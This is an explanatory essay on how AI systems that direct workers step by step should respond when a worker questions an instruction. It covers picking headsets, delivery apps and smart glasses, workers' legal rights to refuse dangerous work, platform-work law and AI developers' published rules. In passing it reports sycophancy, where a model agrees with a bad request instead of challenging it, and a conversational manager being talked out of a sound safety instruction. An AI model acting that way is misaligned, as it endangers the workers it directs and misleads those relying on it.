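# How an AI that directs workers step by step should respond when a worker questions an instruction

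## What it means for an AI to direct work step by step

A directing system is software that gives a worker the next step of a job in real time, by screen, scanner, headset, app or message. It is one part of algorithmic management, the use of software to do some or all of a manager's work, from assigning tasks to monitoring, evaluating and disciplining workers. Warehouse pickers, packers, couriers and delivery drivers have worked under such software for years. Companies have recently begun to put it into camera glasses and into headsets that use a language model, and language-model agents have begun to manage shop staff.

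A worker will eventually doubt an instruction, and she may ask about it, argue with it, refuse it, or do something else without saying so. How the system should respond is a question of both law and design, and it has no single answer because either the worker or the software may be right. Most of the research comes from warehouses and gig platforms, where the software is fairly simple, and little of it tests conversational AI directly.

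### A blocked aisle

Suppose a warehouse worker collects items for orders using voice-directed picking, in which software gives her instructions through a headset. The software uses a list of orders, a map of the shelves and a count of the stock in each slot to plan a short route. It then announces her next stop, such as "aisle fourteen, slot twenty-six." When she gets there, she reads aloud a few check digits from a label. If they match the digits on file, the software tells her how many items to pick. After she picks them and confirms, it updates the stock count, logs the time and moves to the next item on the list.

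This time a pallet has tipped over across the entrance to aisle fourteen. The software has no data about the pallet. It records only that the worker hasn't given the check digits and how long it has been since her last confirmation. The data would look the same if she had stopped to chat, misheard the aisle or hurt her back.

A warehouse worker can see the pallet and the forklift reversing in the only aisle around it, and she knows whether her shoulder aches. She cannot see that the order has to be on a truck at four, that the only other slot for the product is empty, or that the software has sent two colleagues the same way. She knows more than the software about the aisle but less about the rest of the building, and whether her objection is right can depend on either.

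Drivers and couriers face the same problem. In *Lessons from Regulating Automated Management*, Enriquez and Anttila (2025) draw on interviews with platform workers in the United States and Finland. In one of their examples, a driver knew the road was blocked and had to choose between acting on that knowledge and obeying the routing algorithm. In another, an app allowed a courier only a short time for a bicycle trip with a very large climb. They argue that simply asking a worker would have caught such mistakes. They don't count cases, so the examples show that the failure happens but not how often.

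### The main kinds of system

Vocollect headsets are a long-established example of voice picking. The same method also runs on scanners, where a handheld or wrist-mounted terminal shows the location and the worker scans a barcode instead of reading out check digits. In both versions, the worker has a small, fixed set of responses. She can usually ask for a repeat, report that a slot is short of stock, or skip it. If she skips a slot because of a pallet, the record will show the skip but not the reason.

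Packing instructions are narrower in scope. The software computes a box size from the items' recorded dimensions and displays it on a screen at the packing station, as in Amazon's warehouses. If the recorded dimensions are too small, the packer finds out when the lid will not close.

Dispatch software for couriers and drivers chooses who gets a job, puts the stops in order and estimates the time for each. Amazon's delivery app is a large current example. Newsroom America's *Amazon Invests Another $1.9 Billion in Delivery Service Partner Program* (2026), a repost of a company announcement, lists hazard alerts and automatic route adjustments among the app's features. It also reports that Wellspring, Amazon's AI mapping system, has identified 202 million parking locations and 2.8 million building entrances since 2024. The software therefore now holds some information that only drivers used to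 have. But because a map records what is usually true of an address, a driver who is there may still see something that the map misses.

Smart glasses put the instructions in the driver's line of sight. Amazon says the display on its model comes on once the driver has parked, picks out the right packages in the van, gives walking directions to the door and flags hazards on the way. The glasses also scan the packages and record proof of delivery. A controller on the driver's vest has a button for reaching emergency services. Hundreds of drivers have used the glasses since 2025, and *Amazon deploys thousands of smart glasses to delivery drivers* (Garland, 2026) reports a plan for 5,000 pairs in 2026 and more the year after. The September announcement gave a figure of over 20,000 by the end of 2027. *Amazon va équiper ses livreurs de lunettes* (Loupia, 2026) reports that a driver may also bring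 back several thousand photographs of gardens and house fronts from a single round, which Amazon plans to feed into Wellspring.

Guided work has been slower to spread in factories. Campfire, a software company, has previewed a product called Spark that turns manuals and computer-aided design models into work instructions. Williams (2026), in *Turning Company Manuals into AI Work Instructions*, notes that experts are still responsible for checking those instructions. Most earlier trials of augmented reality, which overlays instructions on the worker's view of a machine, did not lead to wider use. Alagusundaram (2026), in *Why Industrial Augmented Reality Pilots Failed To Scale*, argues that scaling up depends less on the headset than on recognising the equipment in view and connecting the display to live data from it. As in the example of the fallen pallet, the usefulness of an instruction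 depends on how well it matches what is in front of the worker.

In February 2026, Burger King was testing a conversational headset assistant called Patty, built on OpenAI's technology, in 500 American restaurants, according to Durbin's Associated Press report *Burger King tests OpenAI-powered headsets that will track the friendliness* (2026). Employees can ask Patty how to make a menu item, or have it take an item off the digital menu when the ingredients run out. It alerts the manager when the drink machine is low on Diet Coke. The company's target is 7,000 North American locations by the end of 2026, according to the Jerusalem Post.

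Patty is an assistant that also does some monitoring. A language-model manager, such as the AI agent that runs a San Francisco shop, goes further and decides what staff should do. It writes its instructions in ordinary language and, unlike a barcode scanner, can take objections the same way. The picker could tell it about the pallet, but she could also talk it out of a sound instruction.

### Advice, and instructions with monitoring behind them

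Whether a worker is free to ignore an instruction from software depends on what happens if she does, which the wording often doesn't show. For example, "Turn left" from a navigation app is advice if nobody minds her turning right, while a polite suggestion is an order if declining it lowers a score that decides next week's shifts.

Amazon's Project Eluna is advisory. *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna* (Greenawalt, 2025) describes it as an AI agent that helps warehouse operators make better-informed decisions, so a person still decides. A recipe from Patty is similarly advice, because the employee asked for it. Yet the same headset can detect whether staff use words such as "welcome", "please" and "thank you", and pass the results to managers. Burger King told the Associated Press that the purpose is coaching and that it does not score individuals. The Jerusalem Post, citing the BBC,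 adds that the headset listens from a car's arrival to its departure and that this contributes to a friendliness rating for the whole location. Because the same device can both advise and monitor employees, an employee needs to know which it is doing before she can judge the consequences of ignoring it.

The consequences for workers are clearer at Domino's. Wilkins (2026), in *Fast Food Companies Are Turning Restaurants Into AI Surveillance Panopticons*, relays a *Fast Company* investigation of Drivosity, an app that many of the chain's drivers must keep open on their own phones throughout a shift. It scores each trip from 1 to 100. Drivers who fall below 85 get a reprimand, and too many low scores can lock a driver out of the app, which amounts to dismissal because the job requires it. Wilkins is openly critical and relies on another outlet's reporting, and Drivosity grades driving but doesn't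 direct each step of a delivery. Still, a score like this, or a pace target (a required rate of work), makes a driver afraid to leave a suggested route.

The position is less clear for the glasses. *Amazon smart glasses will photograph homes, with no opt-out* (Constantin, 2026), a story about pictures of customers' property, reports Amazon's statement that surveillance was never the intent. That statement does not cover what happens to the record when a driver takes a different path to the door. A designer or auditor would need to find out whether the system logs deviations (anything other than what it instructed, whether or not the worker announced it), who sees the log, and whether the worker can attach a reason.

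Close direction can be welcome. Some of the workers Enriquez and Anttila interviewed preferred an automated manager to the human ones they had known in other low-wage jobs, where they described emotional abuse by managers, unstable schedules and shifting expectations. The software's rules were at least consistent, "until they weren't". These workers valued knowing what was expected of them, but complained of being stonewalled when they needed help or wanted to appeal. A system can make expectations clear and still consider objections.

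### The parties and the possible responses

Four parties affect what happens at aisle fourteen. The worker is physically present. The deployer, meaning the employer or platform that runs the system, has set the system's goals. A supervisor may have the authority to overrule the system, but may also be responsible for forty other people at the time. The AI developer supplied the underlying model, often without knowing that anyone would use it to run a warehouse.

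*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026), a review of AI agents in general, offers a useful way to separate these roles. It treats an agent as a configured system of four elements: a model, an environment, whoever delegates authority to it, and a "harness", the review's term for the surrounding software that determines which actions the model can take, what it remembers and whose approval it needs. Delegated authority ranges from making recommendations, through taking reversible actions with approval, to changing things directly. In the warehouse, better language understanding would not help if the model already recognized that a pallet was in the way but couldn't change the route because the deployer had never given it a command to do so.

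The worker fits awkwardly into Zhu and Cai's scheme, which has a separate category for affected people. These people bear the consequences of a system without having delegated anything to it or operated it, so they need their own channels for notice, contestation and remedy. The picker is affected in this sense, but she also physically carries out the system's decisions. Her objection is therefore both a complaint and operating data, and a channel built only for complaints will deliver that data too late to help with the pallet.

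When she objects, the system can respond in five ways. It can defer by withdrawing or changing the instruction, for example by dropping the stop or moving it to the end of the route. It can explain, for instance, that the other slot is empty and the truck leaves at four. It can hold to the instruction, which would be right if she had misheard and was standing at aisle fifteen. It can escalate the disagreement to a human with the authority to decide it. And it can trigger a safety stop, a pause that holds until someone has checked the danger she reported. The system can easily combine several of these. Here it should probably close the aisle to all three pickers, give her another item in the meantime and alert the supervisor to the pallet.

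The system can make two kinds of error: a missed objection, when it holds to an instruction although the worker was right to question it, and a false yield, when it gives way although she was wrong. If it never gives way, it will miss many valid objections. Always giving way would prevent those errors, but it would make trucks late and occasionally let a worker talk the system out of a precaution meant to protect her.

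### Why a worker may follow a bad instruction

*Intelligent AI Delegation*, a February 2026 paper by Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind, defines delegation as transferring authority, responsibility and accountability as well as dividing up a task. Its framework covers delegation from people to AI, from AI to other AI, and from AI to people. A headset that directs a warehouse picker is near one extreme of the paper's scales of granularity, autonomy and monitoring. It gives tiny steps, leaves the worker almost no discretion, and checks every step. The paper also discusses two ideas from the study of organisations that help explain why a worker might not speak up.

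An authority gradient is a gap in capability, experience or authority that is wide enough to impede communication and so cause errors. The term comes from aviation, where the standard example is a co-pilot who notices the captain's mistake and keeps quiet. Researchers have since studied it in medicine, and attribute a significant share of errors there to how senior practitioners supervise. Errors can start with the senior person, who may assume knowledge the junior lacks and leave necessary detail out of an instruction, or with the junior, who may not voice a concern.

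Tomašev and colleagues apply this mainly to AI systems that receive instructions. Such a system may fail to challenge a bad request out of sycophancy, a language model's tendency to agree with the person it is talking to even when they are wrong. Applying the idea to a human picker is a fairly small inference, but the paper does not test it. Software has no rank of its own, but it gives instructions on the deployer's behalf, offers no reasons and may be timing her. Its instructions can also have very little detail, such as "Aisle fourteen".

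For irreversible tasks, such as deleting a database, the paper recommends a steeper authority gradient, so that the party receiving the task has less room to act on its own judgement. This would work badly in a warehouse because it would suppress workers' warnings. The irreversible outcome there is often an injury, and the worker receiving the task is the one who can see it coming.

The zone of indifference is the range of instructions that someone carries out without deliberation or moral scrutiny once they have accepted an authority. The management theorist Chester Barnard introduced the phrase in the 1930s, and he thought no organisation could work without such a zone. A picker who weighed every one of several hundred instructions in a shift would finish very few orders. But the habit is dangerous when an instruction seems harmless and is harmful in context. If a pallet has fallen in aisle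 fourteen, a worker who is sent there while absorbed in the job may start climbing over it before she has thought about whether she should.

For AI agents, Tomašev and colleagues worry most about chains in which A instructs B, B instructs C, and each link passes the request along like an "unthinking router". A directing system is the middle link in such a chain. The deployer sets a goal, the software converts it into steps, and the worker performs them, possibly without anyone examining the steps themselves. They propose "dynamic cognitive friction", meaning that an agent should recognise when a technically safe request has become ambiguous enough in context to justify challenging it or asking for human verification. The software could do this before it gives an instruction, for example by querying a route on which two pickers have just stalled. Expecting the friction from the worker alone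 is less fair, because the seconds she spends questioning a step may count against her.

Citing studies of ride-hailing and logistics that link algorithmic management to worse jobs, stress and health risks, the paper concludes that AI-to-human delegation "does not take into account human welfare". It also cites research in which people and AI did better together when the AI delegated, so its objection is to how companies now use AI to delegate. One of its proposals is a contract, agreed before the task begins, that protects the party doing the work as rigorously as the party assigning it and allows renegotiation when circumstances change. That could suit a freelance courier deciding whether to take a job, but a picker receives her next instruction seconds after the last, so she can renegotiate only by objecting to an instruction.

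### A forecast of AI-directed human labour

Tomašev and colleagues also point to a prediction that far more people will work this way. *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025), written for the research organisation Forethought, describes a feedback loop in which robots build the factories that build more robots. Davidson and Hadshar expect a phase of AI-directed human labour before that loop begins. Cognitive work is easier to automate than physical work, because data on it are more plentiful and it avoids the frictions of the physical world, and even a perfected humanoid robot would take years to manufacture in the millions. With plenty of AI but too few robots, people would do the physical work for a while, many of them having moved from desk jobs where their thinking was no longer needed.

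Under this proposal, workers would wear phones or other sensors with cameras and microphones. AI would monitor their actions and give each of them specific advice in real time, and the accumulated data would be used to improve whole factories and coordinate large projects. The possible gain in physical output is estimated at roughly tenfold. This comes from multiplying a doubling from more productive individual workers, a tripling from better-run organisations and another doubling from the influx of new manual workers, then rounding down from twelve.

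The arithmetic is loose, and Davidson and Hadshar call the piece a rough research note and say they have less confidence than usual in its methods and conclusions. The last doubling comes from having more workers rather than directing them better, which leaves about a sixfold increase from the AI's guidance and planning. The estimate for individuals rests on pay differences among labourers and on studies in which the best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times the average. Those studies show how much workers differ, but not that instructions through an earpiece would close the gap, some of which presumably comes from strength, practice and caring about the job.

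The forecast also suggests what a worker will know that the system does not. A headset camera would have picked up the pallet, but not the ache in her shoulder or how much risk she was willing to run for a case of cooking oil. Davidson and Hadshar claim only that the productivity gains will be possible, and they expect the pace of any rollout to depend on regulation and on how well people adapt to such work. In a footnote, they write that higher productivity might come "at the cost of freedom and other things we hold dear".

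## What the law and AI developers' rules already settle

The law already prohibits some of the responses an AI directing workers might give to an objection. The firmest legal rules concern danger, and they predate most of this software by decades. Newer laws on algorithmic management mostly cover larger decisions rather than individual instructions, such as where a warehouse picker should walk next. AI developers' rules add a few duties toward whoever is talking to the model.

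Suppose the AI tells the picker through her headset to climb to the second level of a rack for her next item. A forklift has hit the rack and buckled one of the uprights holding several tonnes of stock. She says she isn't going up.

### Refusing dangerous work in the United States

Under US federal safety law, workers have no general right to walk off the job over potentially unsafe conditions, according to FindLaw's copy of 29 CFR 1977.12. This rule interprets the ban on retaliating against workers who use their safety rights. The rationale is that employers usually correct a hazard once they hear of it, and that a worker can otherwise request an inspection. An employer who disciplines someone for refusing normal duties on safety grounds therefore does not ordinarily violate that ban.

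There is an exception for serious danger. Garrahan (2016), in *Clarification of the Work Refusal Standard under 29 CFR 1977.12(b)(2)*, a memo to staff of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), lists five conditions that a refusal must meet:

- The worker reasonably fears death or serious injury.
- She refuses in good faith.
- She has no reasonable alternative.
- There is too little time to remove the danger through the usual enforcement channels.
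- Where possible, she has asked the employer to correct the danger, without success.

A buckled upright probably justifies the fear, because a reasonable person who saw it would think the rack might collapse. The memo adds that the risk need not be "imminent", but OSHA's public guidance, *Workers' Right to Refuse Dangerous Work*, is stricter and says workers must genuinely believe an imminent danger exists. Good faith means that the picker is really worried about the rack and isn't using the worry as an excuse to avoid a heavy lift.

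The picker would probably also meet the condition that she had too little time to call OSHA. Garrahan describes a labourer who refused to drive a forklift because, he said, he had never been trained on it. He lost his job about ten minutes later. OSHA staff dismissed his complaint because he hadn't called the agency, and the memo faults them for not asking whether he'd had time to call. A picker whose instructions arrive seconds apart has even less time, unless she has known about the rack all week.

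Asking the employer for a correction is harder when the instruction comes from software. The rule does not specify whether telling a headset counts as telling the employer. If the headset accepts only check digits and a "skip" command, the worker has to find a person to ask. A cautious designer would have the system record her words with the time and send them to a supervisor immediately, so nobody could later dispute that she had asked.

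The system also influences whether she has a reasonable alternative to refusing. Investigators are supposed to check whether the worker could have done a different task, or could easily have done the same one more safely. She may lose her protection if the headset offers her a pick at floor level and she turns that down too, but if it offers only the climb, refusing may be her only option. Promptly offering other work therefore helps both sides, as long as that work is safe.

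Even when a refusal fails the test, the complaint that came before it may still be protected. In another of Garrahan's examples, a labourer reported that poor protective equipment had led to infections in both his hands. He raised the matter again when his agency sent him back to the same site, and the employer fired him for insubordination. According to the memo, his refusal to work was probably unprotected, but his complaints were protected. A deployer therefore can't safely let its software record every refusal that fails the test as insubordination.

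OSHA's own staff have struggled with these distinctions. In fiscal year 2014, about 22 per cent of the cases discussed at two of its review bodies involved a possible misapplication of the refusal rule. These cases had already reached review, so the figure is not the error rate for complaints in general, but it is still a good reason not to have a headset decide whether a refusal is legally valid. The system only needs to stop the climb and get a human to look at the rack.

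A worker may also object to an instruction meant to keep her safe. If the headset tells the picker to stay out of the damaged aisle and she wants to go in to save time, American law doesn't support her. A separate rule, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Employee refusal to comply with safety rules*, lets employers discipline workers solely for refusing to follow appropriate safety rules. Giving way to her would be a false yield, however sure she sounded.

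### The international and European rules

The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labour standards, uses a simpler test in its *Occupational Safety and Health Convention, 1981* (Convention 155). Article 13 protects a worker who has left a situation that she reasonably believes presents "an imminent and serious danger" to her life or health. She doesn't have to show that no other task was available or that an inspector couldn't have come in time. But the danger has to be imminent as well as serious, so a rack that is visibly giving way would qualify more easily than one with an old dent and an overdue repair.

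Under Article 19 she must report the danger to her immediate supervisor straight away. Until the employer has taken any remedial action needed, it can't require workers to return while the serious danger continues. So once the picker has reported the rack, the software directing her shouldn't repeat the slot number every thirty seconds, or move the item to the bottom of her list and send her back an hour later to a rack that nobody has checked. The convention binds only states that have ratified it, and they apply it through their own laws.

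European employers have more detailed duties under the European Union's *Council Directive of 12 June 1989* (1989), usually cited as Directive 89/391. In serious, imminent and unavoidable danger, they must give instructions that enable workers to stop and get to safety, and they may not put anyone at a disadvantage for leaving. They must also warn everyone who may be exposed, as soon as possible. Except in rare cases with good justification, they may not ask people to resume work while the danger remains. Since a headset delivers the employer's instructions, a deployer should assume these duties apply to them. The software would have to withdraw every pick from the damaged rack and warn the picker's colleagues, because canceling only her stop would leave them exposed to the same danger.

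The more sensible reading of "unavoidable" is that the picker couldn't avoid the danger while carrying out the instruction. An employer might read the word more narrowly and argue that she could avoid the danger by staying on the floor, as she did when she refused. National law and the courts decide how far the protection goes, but a designer has no reason to build a system around the narrow reading.

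The directive also requires workers to tell their employer immediately about any situation they have reasonable grounds to think is a serious and immediate danger. A scanner with no way to report a hazard makes it harder for a worker to meet that duty.

### Where the right to refuse stops

The picker may have a better idea, such as using the mobile platform in the next aisle to reach the item from the undamaged side. None of these rules gives her a right to insist on that. In the United States, the availability of an easy, safer way to do the job can even count against her if she refuses. Convention 155 lets her leave and requires her to report the danger, but the employer decides on the remedy.

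Directive 89/391 comes closest to letting workers choose what to do. If there is serious and imminent danger and a worker can't contact the immediate superior responsible, the employer must ensure that she can take appropriate steps to avoid the consequences, using her knowledge and the equipment she has. She may not be put at a disadvantage for doing so unless she was careless or negligent. This would cover blocking off the aisle before someone else walked under the rack, but it wouldn't entitle her to finish the pick in her own way. The directive was written before software managed workers, and a deployer would be unwise to argue that a reply from her headset counts as contact with her superior.

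Outside emergencies, a worker's influence is mostly collective. European employers must consult workers or their representatives on safety, including the safety effects of new technology before it is introduced, and let them make proposals. Employers must also adapt work to the individual to reduce the health effects of working at a predetermined rate. Workers can use these duties to challenge a pace target or the headset's design, but that takes weeks of meetings. The duties don't settle questions about a single instruction, such as which side of the aisle to start on.

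Most objections are about something less serious than a collapsing rack. The driver in Enriquez and Anttila's interviews who knew that a road was blocked was probably in no danger, so the right to refuse dangerous work would not have entitled him to take another route. The same is true of a packer who can see that a box is too small. Employers have wide discretion over such instructions, so the reason for the AI to defer to the worker has to be that the worker is right.

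### What platform workers can demand

Directive 89/391 defines a worker as someone employed by an employer, so it may not cover the many couriers and drivers whom platforms treat as self-employed. Two newer instruments address them directly.

The ILO's member states adopted Convention 193, the *Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026*, on 12 June 2026. Article 5 requires states to give platform workers, whatever their employment status, much the same protection as Convention 155. Workers who have good reason to think that a job puts them in serious and immediate danger must be able to leave it "without suffering undue consequences", and they must inform the platform without delay. A courier whose app sends her through a flooded underpass could turn back, and the app would need to let her report the reason while the delivery was still under way.

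The rights to explanation and review are narrower. Under Article 15, a worker can request a written explanation of significant automated decisions that harm her working arrangements and access to work. She can also request a review, "as appropriate", when a decision withholds money owed to her, suspends or deactivates her account, or ends her engagement. A single instruction to take the underpass would rarely qualify for an explanation and would not qualify for a review, although a suspension for refusing it would.

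The convention requires only that platforms have "appropriate human involvement", but summaries can make it sound more generous. The legal analysis *Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention 2026* (2026), for example, refers to "meaningful human review". Human Rights Watch (2026) reports that negotiators ran out of time to finish a companion recommendation, which might have explained what is appropriate.

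Convention 193 binds only the states that ratify it, and they may exclude limited categories of platforms or workers where special problems arise. It comes into force twelve months after the ILO registers a second ratification, so it can't bind any state before June 2027. The vote to adopt it was 406 to 8, with 36 abstentions. According to Human Rights Watch, the United States voted against it and the United Kingdom abstained, so neither seems likely to ratify it early.

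The European Union's Platform Work Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), goes further on explanations. Under Article 11, people who work through platforms can get an oral or written explanation of "any decision" that an automated decision-making system takes or supports. They can discuss the decision with a contact person who has the competence and authority for that role. They can also request a review, and the platform must reply in writing within two weeks. If the decision infringed their rights, the platform must correct it or, where that is impossible, pay compensation.

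Whether this covers a single instruction depends on how the definitions are read together. An automated decision-making system takes or supports decisions that "significantly affect" workers, including decisions about their safety and how their assignments are organised. On a broad reading, an app that allocates jobs and sets pay is such a system, so a courier could ask it to explain any decision, even an instruction to turn left. On a narrow reading, she could ask about the turn only if the turn itself significantly affected her. The definition's explicit mention of safety supports including at least instructions that affect safety. Until courts settle the question, a platform that can explain its routing on request is safe on either reading.

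Even on the broad reading, the directive gives the courier at the underpass little immediate help. A two-week deadline suits a dispute over pay or a suspension, but it is too long for a delivery in progress. The directive requires explanations "without undue delay", but it doesn't require the platform to pause an instruction while a worker questions it.

Article 10 requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate an account, or any equally detrimental decision. Platforms must also employ enough people to oversee automated decisions and give them the authority to override those decisions. These staff do not have to approve each instruction in advance. But an app that automatically locked out a courier for turning back at the water would break Article 10, even if its route had been sound.

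Article 12, on safety and health, is the most likely to cover individual instructions. It applies to platform workers with an employment relationship and covers automated systems that affect them "in any manner", so the effect need not be significant. Platforms must assess the risks of accidents and of mental and physical strain, take preventive measures and provide effective reporting channels. They may not use the systems in ways that put undue pressure on workers or otherwise endanger them. A route that a courier could finish on time only by running red lights would be hard to defend, even if each turn on it looked harmless.

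The directive also restricts how a system may detect an objection. Platforms may not process personal data about a worker's emotional or psychological state, or use personal data to infer her state of health. An app that analyzed a courier's voice for frustration, or used her pace to infer that she was ill, would probably be unlawful even if the aim was to make her work easier. The platform would do better to give her a simple way to say what is wrong.

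If the facts indicate direction and control under national law, the directive also presumes that the worker is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. Courts and authorities must look at how the work is actually done, including the use of automated systems. A platform that requires couriers to follow every turn and penalises every deviation therefore creates evidence against its claim that they are independent.

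These rights depend on national legislation, which most member states have not passed, although the deadline was 2 December 2026. The day before the deadline, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) counted three countries with the required laws: Italy, Slovakia and Estonia. *Only four EU countries met the deadline* (Stawiska, 2026) put the final number at four, and Haász (2026), relying on the same report, names Lithuania as the fourth. Haász adds that Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had implemented parts of the directive, and that Malta and Cyprus already had laws giving platform workers an employment status. In most of the other 23 countries, a courier would struggle to enforce Articles 10 to 12 against a private platform today.

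### Rules that reach the warehouse

A picker on a retailer's payroll gets little from either platform instrument, because both cover services that a platform organises at a recipient's request and her employer runs a warehouse. Software also manages many people in ordinary jobs like hers, and a law limited to platforms will miss them. Wolters Kluwer's *Same Algorithm, Different Rights?* cites a 2025 OECD survey of 6,047 managers. In the United States, 90 per cent of the managers worked in firms with at least one algorithmic management tool, and the average for the European countries surveyed was 79 per cent. The survey counted tools as modest as scheduling software, so the share of firms that direct work step by step will be much smaller.

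The European Union's AI Act extends to ordinary workplaces. Its list of high-risk uses includes AI systems that allocate tasks based on a person's behaviour or traits, and systems that monitor and evaluate workers' performance. Software that orders the picker's stops purely by distance might fall outside the list, but an AI system that also scores her speed would probably fall within it. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) says more generally that not every AI system used in employment is high-risk.

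An employer must tell affected workers and their representatives about a high-risk system before using it, and must assign oversight to people with the competence and authority to do it. These duties apply to the system as a whole. The Act also gives individuals a right to an explanation, but only for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, such as a dismissal based on a worker's pick rate. An order to pick from slot twenty-six would seldom qualify.

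An amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed the main duties for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Employment is among the fields affected, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Since February 2025, however, employers may not use AI to infer workers' emotions from biometric data such as their voices, except for medical or safety reasons. An employer could use a headset to infer from the picker's tone whether she was really afraid of the rack only if that use fell within the exception.

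In the United States, the closest equivalents are state laws on warehouse quotas. They regulate the pace target behind the instructions. California's took effect in 2022, and New York, Minnesota, Washington and Oregon have since passed their own. California's law requires large warehouse employers to give each worker a written description of any quota that applies to her and of what may happen if she misses it. She does not have to meet a quota that prevents her from taking meal or rest breaks, using the bathroom or complying with health and safety law. She can also request records of her own work speed if she believes a quota has interfered with those rights.

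A quota law could matter a great deal once the picker reports the damaged rack, although it doesn't settle whether she should climb it. If she spends four minutes reporting the damage and waiting for a supervisor, and those minutes put her below target, the employer may be penalising her for following safety law. A deployer can avoid this by pausing the quota timer when a worker reports a danger. The law is less useful in a dispute about an inefficient route, because a quota can frustrate workers and still be lawful.

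### What AI developers require of their models

Where a language model gives the instructions, the developer's published rules also matter. Anthropic's constitution of January 2026, which the company uses to train its general-access Claude models, distinguishes operators from users. An operator is a business that builds on the model and usually instructs it through a system prompt, which contains standing directions that the people talking to the model may never see. A user is someone who talks to the model outside that prompt and whose instructions it should give weight to. For a system that directs workers, the operator would normally be the deployer or a software company working for it.

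The model should generally follow an operator's reasonable instructions without demanding reasons, much as a new employee would follow a manager's. But an operator may only limit or adjust the help users get, and may not turn the model against users' basic interests. Whatever the system prompt contains, the model should tell users what it can't help with, so they can look elsewhere. It should give basic safety information or point to emergency services when someone's life is at risk. It shouldn't deceive users in ways that harm them, or help with illegal action against them.

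This means that if a picker counts as a user, the model should still tell her to get clear of the rack, even if the deployer has told it never to discuss refusing a task. It could decline to debate employment law with her, but it shouldn't tell her that she has no right to refuse, and it shouldn't help the deployer punish her for a refusal that the law protects. On an ordinary pick, though, the deployer's choice of route would normally prevail over hers.

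Whether the worker counts as a user is less certain and, under the constitution, depends on her role in the conversation. A picker who speaks to the model through a headset, and whose requests it is meant to act on, fits the description well. Someone who works for an AI shop manager may not. Her message might reach the model through a messaging tool, alongside supplier emails and stock reports, while the model is meant to follow only the shop owner's instructions. The model would then treat her message as information to consider rather than as an instruction.

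The model would still owe her the honesty and consideration that the constitution calls for toward people who are not its principals (those whose instructions count), and it shouldn't harm or deceive her on a principal's behalf. But she would lose the specific guarantees that operators can't remove, such as being told what the model can't help with. It seems wrong for that to depend on whether her words reach the model through a microphone or a messaging tool, since she has to carry out the instruction either way. The constitution was evidently written with customers and members of the public in mind more than people who take orders from the model.

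OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, leaves a similar gap. The October 2026 version makes faithfulness to human intent the foundation, within firm boundaries set by OpenAI, and treats instructions as ordinarily the clearest signal of what people value. It also lists human agency and care among its values. But when a warehouse operator wants the item and the picker wants to stay on the floor, the AI has two human intentions to be faithful to. Earlier versions ranked a developer's instructions above a user's and gave tool outputs no authority by default, so an employee whose messages came through a tool would have ranked low there too.

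Developers' rules are also weaker than laws. A picker can't take Anthropic to a labour inspector for breaching its constitution, and training doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. These documents also don't apply to the scanners and route planners that direct most such work today, because they contain no language model. A deployer that uses a language model can provide much of the missing protection by stating in the system prompt that the workers are users and that a report of danger stops the task, whatever the schedule.

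## Why workers stay silent, and how to make objecting safe

Legal protections and a well-designed model do little for a worker who never objects, and objecting usually slows her down. The picker at the fallen pallet can report it and fall behind while she waits for an answer, or she can squeeze past and keep up her pace. If she believes a slow hour could reduce her pay, lower her rating or get her fired, she will often squeeze past. The software then logs an ordinary pick, and the pallet is still there for the next person.

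The fullest account of this comes from Amazon's warehouses. Bernie Sanders, chairman of the US Senate's HELP Committee, which covers labour, opened an investigation of the company in June 2023, and the committee's majority staff published their report, *The “Injury-Productivity Trade-off”*, in 2024. Nearly 500 workers described their experiences to the staff. Those with bad experiences had more reason to come forward than contented workers, so the report can't show how typical their stories are. Amazon handed over only 285 documents, nearly half of them training materials for first-aid staff. But the rest include disciplinary records and internal studies, which are harder to dismiss because the company wrote them.

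### How a pause becomes a warning

Amazon sets an hourly item target for many of these jobs, which workers call their "rate". Pickers in warehouses with robots reported targets of 350 to 450 items an hour. Some workstations also have a timer that restarts with every scan. One worker had to average no more than 13 seconds between scans over his whole shift, including time spent stretching, using the toilet, dealing with a faulty machine or talking to a colleague.

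Suppose the picker has the same 13-second target and spends four minutes reporting a hazard, when she would normally have made about 18 scans. To bring her average back within the next hour, she would have to scan every 12.2 seconds, which is tiring but possible. A single report therefore sets her back fairly little. It matters more when combined with all the other interruptions of a ten-hour shift, because the software also adds up the time when she isn't scanning.

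Amazon calls this "unknown idle time", and it uses the label "time off task" for workers who accumulate more than an hour of it in a shift. Managers can watch the figures during the shift. They ask a worker to explain the gaps, decide how much to excuse and may issue a warning for the rest. A worker at one warehouse said that more than 30 minutes in a shift was enough for a written warning. Eight hazard reports of four minutes each would exceed that limit, even without any toilet breaks.

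Amazon's own records include an example of the procedure. On 22 December 2023, an employee in a warehouse of about a million square feet had 48 minutes of idle time between 7:30 and 12:10, and said this was because of several trips to the restroom. The manager excused 14 minutes for the walk there and back and issued a first written warning for the other 34. According to the warning, the employee had identified "no process related barriers", which implies that a jammed conveyor or a blocked aisle might have been an acceptable excuse.

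Even so, the worker has to remember that the aisle was blocked and persuade a manager of it. In two cases in the same file, the manager responded to the idle time more than ten days later. Some workers now time their interruptions on a watch or write them in a notebook. A first warning can lead to a final one and then to dismissal.

Each week, Amazon also ranks workers by speed against others doing the same job in the same building. The slowest 5 per cent may face discipline once they have worked at least 160 hours. A picker who stops to report hazards can therefore fall in the ranking if her colleagues keep working. Her immediate manager may not be much help, since managers have targets too. Several told the committee that they had to coach the slowest workers every shift, and one said that managers must explain a bad day's numbers to site and regional leadership.

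Amazon disputes this picture. It has said publicly that it has no quotas and, more recently, no "fixed quotas". Its lawyers told the committee that Amazon disciplines only a minority of fulfilment-centre workers for speed and dismisses very few. The committee calls the denial wordplay, because Amazon has described "target performance expectations" in detail. The lawyers may well be right that few workers are dismissed, but a picker can still be afraid, because she sees the timer all day and has no way of knowing the dismissal rate.

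Regulators had objected to the pace before the report came out. In 2023 OSHA recommended fewer repetitions and more breaks at several Amazon warehouses, and in June 2024 California fined the company nearly $6 million over its work quotas.

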